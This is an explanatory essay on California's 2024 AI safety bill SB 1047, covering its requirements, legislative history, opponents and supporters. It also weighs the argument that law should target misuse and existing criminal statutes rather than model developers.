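# The "regulate misuse, not models" argument in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047

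## What SB 1047 required and who opposed it

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable models of the day. In the bill's opening findings, legislators warned that future AI might help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

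Opponents objected to SB 1047 on many grounds, including cost, vague wording, possible conflict with the US Constitution and harm to California's economy. One objection was that the state should control the physical means of making weapons and punish people who use AI to do harm, but not regulate the development of models. Model-level regulation puts legal duties on whoever trains or releases an AI model, whatever people later use it for. Misuse is the use of a model by someone else to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.

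The strength of the objection depends partly on what the bill required of developers, which the two sides often described differently. The text also kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a tracking service's list of the bill's versions, shows at least six amended versions between May and 22 August. This account uses the last one, which went to the governor.

### The models and the harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were models whose training took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations. The developer estimated the cost from the average market price of rented cloud computing at the start of training.

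The bill had separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on extra data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that entailed. A model with lesser changes was generally a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take some care over it. The clause on small fine-tuning runs is oddly drafted. Read literally, it covers only those that cost more than $10 million, so a hobbyist's cheap fine-tune of a downloaded model seems to fall outside the definition. Developers still had to test for the risk of such modifications.

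Starting in 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two operation counts by regulation every year. The dollar minimums would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

The number of models the bill would have covered was disputed from the start. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations in August 2024: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the companies had trained these models from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied. The firm had a stronger argument about the trend. It cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate the largest runs would go from 3×10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months.

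The duties all pointed at one concept, "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
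- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties". It covered harm that a model caused itself or "materially enabled" someone else to cause. It excluded some harms, including those resulting from information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

### What developers had to do

Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to state when the company would shut the model down, specifically enough for an outsider to check whether the company had done what it said. The company had to name a senior employee responsible for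 compliance and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. The state's Attorney General could request the full version.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and testing. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer judged this itself and did not need official approval for a release, but the state could challenge its judgment in court.

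Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions a sensible person would take given the risk. The California Legislature listed four factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. The comparison with rivals would probably have mattered a good deal in practice, because it would have tied the legal standard to what the better companies were already doing.

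The shutdown duty drew more alarm than its final wording justified. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the operation of the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold. The bill did not require it to. Open-weight developers were constrained more by the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and by the duty to take care over derivatives, both of which applied to open-weight releases.

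The bill also required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. It also outlined a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be built if the legislature funded it.

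The bill made the Attorney General responsible for enforcement. The only private action it provided for was an employee's request for an injunction against retaliation, though people could still sue under other laws. The civil penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the bottom of the covered range, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

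The Attorney General could seek these penalties only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also allowed damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. A $10 million penalty is 2 percent of the $500 million in losses at which a cyberattack became a critical harm, so after a catastrophe the damages would have far exceeded the penalty.

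### From February to the veto

The committee votes and the first Senate vote below come from LegiScan's *Votes*, which reproduces roll calls up to July. For the final votes, FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, and a copy of Wikipedia's article of the same title gives both totals.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
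|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | An Assembly committee sends it to the Judiciary Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | The Judiciary Committee sends it to Appropriations | 9–1 |
| 15 August | The Appropriations Committee passes it, with amendments | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's version | 30–9 |
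| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine over the summer, while Wiener was making concessions. The largest came in August, and comparing the final text with the passages Andreessen Horowitz quoted on 2 August shows what changed.

The earlier text required developers to certify their risks to the state under penalty of perjury. In a letter organised by the incubator Y Combinator, start-up founders wrote that developers could therefore go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, an important claim in the campaign against the bill. Wiener rejected this on 1 July in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called it "flatly untrue". Wiener and Lovely were right about the claim as the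 founders put it, because perjury requires a wilful falsehood and a failure of foresight is not one. Andreessen Horowitz conceded this and turned to the more reasonable worry that officers would be swearing to judgments about inherently uncertain risks. The final bill kept a signed statement but dropped the perjury clause.

The final bill also dropped the proposed new regulator. As early as March, the bill included a state entity to oversee frontier development, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). By July, this entity was called the Frontier Model Division. The final bill replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve rules written by the Government Operations Agency. The board would have seats for the open-source community, industry and weapons experts.

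The standard of conduct also softened. Developers originally needed a protocol to "provide reasonable assurance" against creating a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" critical harm. The final version required them to take reasonable care against a risk of causing or "materially enabling" it. Adding "materially" narrowed the duty, because almost any general tool enables crime in some loose sense.

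Lawmakers also narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the July text let the Attorney General seek the 10 and 30 percent penalties for a violation alone, and let courts order a model shut down or deleted. The final text no longer mentioned deletion and allowed the penalties only in cases of actual harm or imminent danger, though the state could still seek an injunction for any violation.

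The amendments also addressed several smaller complaints in the same letter, including the lack of a cost floor for fine-tuning and the extension of the shutdown duty to models outside a developer's control. The "regulate misuse" camp wanted the duty moved off the developer, and none of the amendments did that. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for the added flexibility but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill's underlying construction still had substantial problems.

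### The opponents and their stakes

People who build on open models objected first. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, publicly raised concerns in May. In June, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an interview with one of its partners, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, which objected to regulating at the level of the model. Its letter to Wiener followed on 2 August. In the letter, the firm said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms.

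Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups at their earliest stage, wrote to two Assembly committee chairs in June, as Politico reported on June 21 in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). About 140 AI start-ups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Hardly any company at that stage trains a $100 million model. Andreessen Horowitz answered that many start-ups had raised more than that, but the money a company raises is not the same as the computing cost of one training run. The bill would have affected the start-ups mostly indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains, and they feared that the bill would cut off the supply. Y Combinator and Andreessen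 Horowitz also both owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

Meta was the most important supplier. Its Llama models were open-weight, and the bill's duties would have applied to each sufficiently large release. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, sent a letter to Newsom's staff and key lawmakers. Another Politico newsletter, *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), noted that this was the company's first public intervention on state AI regulation. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google and Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers at length. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) observed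 that all three companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

Academic critics gave the campaign against the bill credibility that investors could not. Fortune (2024) named three of them in July: the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

The remaining opponents wrote in August. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's national association, wrote on the 6th. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote on the 7th, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She said she rarely gave the state legislature her views, and cited her committee's jurisdiction over AI. That gave her something of a stake, because a state law would regulate an area that Congress regarded as its own. Mozilla (2024) wrote on the 8th with EleutherAI and Hugging Face,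 two organisations central to open AI development. Their letter was among the milder opposition, since it supported the bill's goals and asked for changes.

Representative Ro Khanna issued a statement opposing the bill on August 13, members of Congress wrote to Newsom against it on the 15th, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it soon after. OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated directly, then opposed it too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on the 22nd in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* reported that a coalition of technology groups also asked for a veto in the week of the final votes.

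The bill's formal sponsors were four Democratic legislators, with Wiener as lead author. Its best-known backers outside the legislature were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI. Fortune also named two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Supporters had far less money than opponents. ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener presented the bill as a "commonsense measure" that turned promises the large AI companies had already made into law, and this was his main argument for it. If that is right, the companies were in a little awkward a position, because they had made some of those promises to the White House and then resisted a statute to the same effect. This applies less to the researchers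 and start-ups who opposed the bill, since they had made no such promises.

### The argument in four premises

Opponents seldom set out the case for regulating misuse in full. Put together from its parts, it has four premises:

1. Developers cannot control what other people do with a model, so responsibility for misuse belongs to those people.
2. The law already forbids making and using weapons of mass destruction, so new duties on developers duplicate it.
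3. Models add little to the danger. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other sources, such as the internet.
4. The physical steps of making a weapon are the right place for control.

The alternative in the last premise is downstream controls, meaning any safeguards that act after a model's release, from criminal law to checks on purchases. Those that cover the materials and equipment needed for a weapon are physical controls. One example is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check orders and customers for signs of danger.

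The case against the bill's weapons provisions is strong if models add almost nothing to the danger, even if developers could control every user. If models add a lot, existing criminal law and physical controls must contain the extra risk without the developer's help. Whether they can depends more on laboratories and supply chains than on software.

Few opponents held all four premises. Y Combinator wrote that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools", and Meta similarly objected to making developers liable for things they are not equipped to prevent. Andreessen Horowitz cited the federal statutes on weapons of mass destruction and bioweapons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts, an objection that does not depend on any of the four premises.

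## The claim that developers cannot control what users do

Opponents of SB 1047 raised several objections based on the premise that developers cannot control what others do with a model. Y Combinator thought it unfair to blame toolmakers for what criminals choose to do. Meta said developers lacked the means to prevent some harms, especially after an open-weight release. Andrew Ng argued that a model is a general-purpose technology and that the state should regulate its applications instead. These objections need separate answers because, if developers turned out to have a good deal of control, Meta's would fail but Y Combinator's might still hold.

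### The letters from Y Combinator and Meta

In Y Combinator's letter of June 2024, founders argued that responsibility for the misuse of large language models should rest "with those who abuse these ...", as quoted by Silicon Republic. They said that developers often cannot predict every application of their models, and that liability for misuse they never intended could stifle innovation and discourage investment in research. They asked for a "more balanced approach", no more burdensome than the rules that earlier technologies had faced. Wiener complained on 1 July that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had offered him a realistic alternative.

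The founders' point about blame does not settle who should have legal duties, because two people can be at fault for the same harm. A court can convict a poisoner and still find that the pharmacist was careless in selling the poison. Their point about prediction is weaker than it looks, since SB 1047 did not require developers to predict every use. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply by the bill's defenders to the House Democrats who opposed it, conceded that nobody could foresee every harm, but said the bill required only reasonable care in testing for critical harms and taking precautions.

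Meta made a more technical case in a five-page letter from Rob Sherman. According to *Big Tech and the little guy*, the letter's main complaint was that developers would be liable for scenarios they "aren't equipped to prevent". *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by GovTech, quoted Meta's phrase "disproportionate obligations on model developers". Sherman was most worried about open models. He wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner, and that the risk of liability would discourage companies from sharing their technology.

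Sherman also said that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. That was a fair complaint in mid-2024, but developers would be able to test once the benchmarks matured, so it doesn't show that they are powerless. Nor did reasonable care depend on an official benchmark. Companies could have looked to their rivals' precautions, which would have involved some guesswork but was not impossible.

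The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, wrote in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that after a third party downloads an open model, "by design developers no longer have control". The Alliance was objecting to the bill's shutdown requirement, which it read as covering every derivative of a model.

After the August amendments, R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a joint letter from opponents, said that the bill's fundamental problem remained: "it regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories quoted eight Californian members of Congress, who had called it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control" their users. The bill did not require complete control. The members' other objection, about privacy, was stronger. A company that looks for misuse has to scan what its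 customers type, and most of those customers are doing nothing wrong. This is a real drawback of controlling users, but it arises only because developers can control them to some extent.

### Ng, LeCun and Li

Ng founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and wrote about the bill in its newsletter. *Blenders versus bombs, or why California's proposed AI law is bad for everyone* defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as an implementation that meets particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and blenders and bombs are applications of it. Ng accepted that some AI applications, such as those in healthcare, are risky. He objected that a model's builder might be liable if someone used the model to do, say, $500 million in damage, and he thought it practically impossible for any builder to rule out such misuse.

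His distinction works well for healthcare but less well for weapons. A company that sells a diagnostic tool knows what the tool is for and can test it on the kind of patients who will need it, and a regulator can easily find the company. But if someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a nerve agent, no company has designed or sold that application. The application is the crime itself, so regulating it means punishing the criminal. The motor is also an imperfect comparison for a hosted model, which customers reach through the developer's own servers. The developer receives every request, whereas a motor manufacturer does not see what each motor is doing.

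In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng said he would support a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for AI-generated content, and more investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Watermarking is a little awkward for his position, because the company that builds or runs the model usually has to add the mark. He also feared that a jury might decide years later that precautions a developer had sincerely thought sufficient were unreasonable. Doctors and engineers already face that risk under negligence law, but AI developers had more reason to worry because their industry had few settled practices for a jury to consult.

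On 12 July, LeCun called Ng's argument "excellent" in a post on X that Fortune (2024) reproduced, and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". In The Nation, Lovely (2024) quoted him asking whether the bill would end California's technology industry. These remarks concern the bill's effects on the industry, not whether developers can prevent misuse. LeCun worked for Meta, so he also had a direct financial tie to the outcome.

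Li (2024) made her case in an opinion piece on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*. She wrote that when someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the person responsible. She thought it impossible for each developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", to predict every use. The example was a poor one, because budding coders do not train models that cost $100 million. Unlike Ng, she did not call in the piece for regulating applications, but she came close when she complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, which are harms from particular uses.

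Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the Stanford institute Li co-directs receives funding from technology companies including Google and IBM. This is a looser tie than LeCun's, because the money goes to the institute, not to Li herself.

In his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li that her account of the bill did not match his reading of it and that she had not offered enough of an alternative. Li had some basis for her reading on one point. She feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explained that an amendment of 20 June limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those under the developer's control, but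 left the duty for "a covered model" without that limit. When Li wrote, a careful reader could have read the bill as either including or excluding models outside the developer's control.

Yoshua Bengio answered Li nine days later in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), which Wiener's office helped to place. He agreed that developers lose control of an open model on release. He cited an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could not take the model back. Bengio argued that for much more capable models, the law has to act before release. He and Li disagreed more about when the law should judge developers than about what developers can do.

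### Liability and the threat of jail

In a letter of 1 July, Wiener responded to Y Combinator's complaint about liability. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for injuries. He described SB 1047 as far narrower because only the Attorney General could sue, and only if the model cost more than $100 million, the developer had neglected testing or precautions, and a catastrophe had followed.

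The last of these conditions did not match the July version of the bill. Legislators did not narrow the state's power to sue before any harm until August, and Brookings reported that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the change. Being open to a lawsuit also does not mean a developer is likely to lose it. When a third party deliberately commits a crime, the victim usually has to show that the defendant should have foreseen it, and Wiener cited no case in which an AI developer had lost on that ground. He was more cautious with the Chronicle, saying that developers would "probably" face liability for such disasters anyway. He was right that the bill did not invent liability for developers, but it would probably have made that liability easier to establish by writing the duty into a statute and giving it to the Attorney General to enforce.

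Both sides compared developers to car makers. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz told an interviewer the bill was like holding manufacturers liable for every accident in which the driver had modified the car. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, answered in the Chronicle's story that a car maker is liable when its seat belts fail. Midha's comparison fit the earlier drafts better than the final one. Brookings found that under the 16 May version, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Under the final bill, a company that did extensive and costly fine-tuning took on the duties itself, and the original developer had to take only reasonable care with respect to lesser changes.

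Some of the fears went well beyond the bill. Carlos Gaitan runs Benchmark Labs, a San Diego company that makes AI weather forecasts. He acknowledged that the bill did not cover his company yet. But he worried that if his models grew and an arsonist used one of his forecasts, "I would be liable for that", though a weather forecast is unlikely to count as a material contribution to arson.

Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse rested on the certificate that the bill then required under penalty of perjury. Ng noted that the certificate had to include an analysis of the critical harms that the model "might reasonably cause or enable", a subject on which leading researchers disagree. But an honest mistake in the analysis would not have been perjury, as Wiener's letter stressed. Brookings confirmed that California's perjury standard requires the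 person to know that the statement is false.

Other opponents put the claim more carefully. In its interview with Midha, a16z said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the proposed regulator could lead to jail, which is correct if the developer knows the statement is false. Ng evidently understood that intent mattered, because he noted that a developer could rely on expert advice in its defense. He feared the expense and anxiety of proving that it had not lied deliberately. Some critics also warned, according to Brookings, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, though prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and rarely win when they do.

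Wiener overstated his side as well. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* quoted him telling Politico in June, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison". Under that month's text, a developer who knowingly lied in its certificate could in principle have gone to prison. The August amendments removed that possibility by replacing perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government. Y Combinator's version of the jail claim was therefore wrong about the June text, and no version of it applied to the bill that reached Newsom.

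### Whether a model can recognise misuse

The best theoretical case for the premise was *AI safety is not a model property*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024. It did not mention SB 1047. It argued that the danger of an output usually depends on context that the model does not have, because an attacker can leave it out of the request. A model that must never help an attacker therefore has to refuse every request of the same kind, including the innocent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that making such a model is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

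Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a notice that a deadline is close and a request to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences belong where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

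They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the work is obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A would-be attacker's questions about these steps would mostly concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to rule out helping an attacker. Disinformation is even harder to prevent, because a model that never wrote a falsehood would still be useful to a propagandist. They cited research on social media which found that true but misleading content had increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content had.

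*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the trade group Chamber of Progress, used a phishing example to argue against the bill. It imagined a hacker who writes all his own malicious code and asks a model only for a professional-sounding email, written as if from a plant's IT director. It asked how the developer could know the hacker's intent. The developer probably could not, but under the bill's final text it would not have needed to know, because the email is neither an attack by the model nor precise instructions for one.

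Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They first included nonconsensual intimate images, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person depicted has consented. They still thought many developers were right to refuse all requests for nudes, because users lose much less from that than from a refusal to write emails. The model lacks the context in both cases, but the two differ in how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent.

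Requests about weapons vary in this respect. General questions about growing cells resemble the emails, since thousands of students and researchers ask them. A request to make a dangerous virus spread more easily resembles the nudes, since few people have a good reason to ask, and a developer could give vetted laboratories separate access. Refusing such requests would not stop an attacker who asked only general questions, but reasonable care does not require a developer to guarantee safety. Cullen (2024) made a similar reply to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some precautions work best in the model and others in the system around it or at the point of use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

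The essay also gives little support to Y Combinator's view of responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the social costs of misuse, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but saw no existing legal way to make developers do so. As a first step, they proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

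They linked that proposal to the "least cost avoider" principle from the economics of law, which holds that responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In their letter on the bill, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face similarly asked lawmakers to consider how far developers and deployers, who put models to use in products or services, can each "cause or mitigate harms". These organisations are among the strongest advocates of open models, yet under their principle developers may still be responsible, depending on the kind of model and the stage at which someone tries to prevent the harm.

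| Stage | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer can filter the training data, teach the model to refuse and test for dangerous abilities | The developer can do the same |
| Release | The developer can start with a few vetted customers and withdraw the model later | The developer can withhold the model, but cannot recall it after release |
| Use | The developer can filter requests, monitor accounts and suspend users | A company that hosts the model for others can do this; nobody can do it for a copy on a private computer |
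| After modification | Customers usually modify the model through the developer's own service, where the developer can check the changes | Anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards |

The developer of a hosted model can usually prevent misuse that passes through its own servers with much less effort than anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor explained that monitoring is easier than building a model that refuses correctly, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model must often judge a single request. If an attack has already happened, the analyst can also use it as evidence of the user's intent. The prospect of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. Police would have to find the same person without the developer's records. The developer has no such advantage in preventing what someone later does in a laboratory.

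Some developers were already monitoring for misuse when Y Combinator wrote its letter. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a blog post on how Microsoft and OpenAI had worked to detect and disrupt hacking groups that used language models. They called the post a small exception, because developers generally disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked. The example shows that a company can find some hostile users and act against them, but not how many it missed.

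Bengio noted that many large developers had made commitments at an AI summit in Seoul similar to their promises to the White House. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) added that a presidential order of October 2023 already required companies building certain powerful models to disclose their red-team results before a public release. The association cited the order to argue that the bill would confuse companies with a second set of standards. But if companies could meet the federal requirement, they could look for dangers before users found them.

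Requiring a company to test its model does not ensure that it tests thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that a developer has good reason not to discover how useful its model is to hackers, because if it cannot prevent the misuse, it will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers. They wanted outsiders with better incentives to lead the testing. SB 1047 left the testing itself to the developer. Bengio defended this arrangement as a light touch, although he wrote in the same article that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework".

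The premise is much stronger for open-weight models, because developers lose most of the cheap precautions when they release the weights. Brookings reported in September 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. At that price, training a downloadable model to refuse dangerous requests will stop hardly anyone except careless users. Narayanan and Kapoor's monitoring rule would cover companies that host open models for others, but an attacker can avoid those companies by running a copy privately.

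Before release, the developer of an open model has as much control as any other developer. It can test the model, try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it, and withhold it if the risk is still too high. Withholding is the only one of these precautions that nobody can later undo, and much of the loss would fall on other people. Opponents of the bill wrote in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) that open models had been essential to research on safety and on how AI systems work inside. They described the bill as a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

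That description would have been accurate only if models near the frontier posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Narayanan and Kapoor thought open and closed models had to be compared separately for each kind of misuse. With other researchers, they had found that open models added little risk in automatically detecting software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in creating nonconsensual intimate images. The lack of control is therefore a poor reason to exempt developers of hosted models from a duty of reasonable care. It is a good reason not to hold developers of open-weight models to promises about what happens after release, but whether they should sometimes have to withhold a model depends on how much the model would add to an attacker's abilities.

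## The claim that existing criminal law already covers weapons

Even a developer that can control its users may not need a new legal duty if existing law already covers the danger. In its letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047 unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction (18 U.S.C. § 2332a), create biological weapons (§ 175) or carry out large cyberattacks (§ 1030). The firm said a law aimed at AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct" would bring "little marginal benefit".

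The claim also supported Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit, and the firm put SB 1047's benefits to California at "essentially nil". That estimate is about right if criminal law already achieves what the bill would, and too low otherwise.

### What the three statutes forbid

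Section 2332a of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who, without lawful authority, uses a weapon of mass destruction, or threatens, attempts or conspires to use one. The definition includes bombs and other destructive devices, weapons that spread toxic chemicals or dangerous radiation, and any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin. The section covers attacks by or against Americans abroad, attacks on US government property anywhere, and attacks inside the country that have some link to interstate commerce, as nearly any large attack would. The sentence is any term of years up to life in prison, or death if someone dies. The text doesn't specify a mental state, but attempt and conspiracy inherently require intent, and courts rarely interpret a crime this serious as having no mental element.

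Andreessen Horowitz cited this section as a ban on "creating" weapons of mass destruction, but it covers using them. Building such a weapon violates the section only if it amounts to an attempt or a conspiracy to use the weapon.

This makes little difference for biological weapons, because section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) applies much earlier. It is a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or any organisation do so. Attempts, threats and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment. FindLaw (2024), a legal reference site, shows the same wording for this offence as of January 2024.

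A second offence in section 175 is easier to prove because prosecutors do not have to show that the person planned an attack. A person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify.

The third statute, section 1030, is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Andreessen Horowitz evidently had in mind the part that punishes people who damage computers without authorisation, for instance by intentionally sending malicious code. It also covers attempts and conspiracies.

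All three statutes apply to everyone, including companies. Prosecutors could charge an AI developer that knowingly helped a terrorist organisation make a biological weapon. But a developer that carelessly released a model which then helped a terrorist would not have acted knowingly, and none of the three statutes requires developers to test their models before release.

### One case in four stages

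Suppose a person acting alone asks a covered model for help developing a biological weapon, without the developer's knowledge. The table shows how the law would apply at each stage if SB 1047 had been enacted.

| Stage | The person under criminal law | The developer under criminal law | The developer under negligence law | The developer under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Usually no offence yet, unless he threatens someone or agrees on a plan with others | No duty to test, monitor or report | Perhaps a duty of reasonable care, but nobody has a claim yet | Must already have tested the model and taken reasonable care over safeguards; the state can seek an injunction if it has not |
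| Acquisition | Up to life in prison for acquiring an agent for use as a weapon | No change | No change | Must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours |
| Attempt | Up to life in prison, even if the attempt fails | No change | Usually no claim, because nobody is hurt | Penalties become possible if a violation posed an imminent threat |
| Attack | Up to life in prison, or death if someone dies | No offence without knowledge or intent | Victims can sue, but must usually show that the developer should have foreseen the crime | Penalties and damages if a violation caused the harm |

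The attacker would also owe his victims compensation under tort law, but almost certainly couldn't pay it. SB 1047 imposed no duties on the attacker.

Criminal law is weakest at the planning stage. A conspiracy needs an agreement between at least two people, so planning with a chatbot does not count. An attempt generally requires a substantial step towards the crime, and asking questions will often fall short of that. The word "develops" in section 175 might cover some design work, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the person meant to produce a weapon. The statute is strong by the acquisition stage, when the police can arrest a suspect long before anyone is hurt, so it is unfair to say that the opponents wanted to wait for an attack and then punish it. Still, an early arrest depends on someone noticing, and the developer of a hosted model may hold the first evidence.

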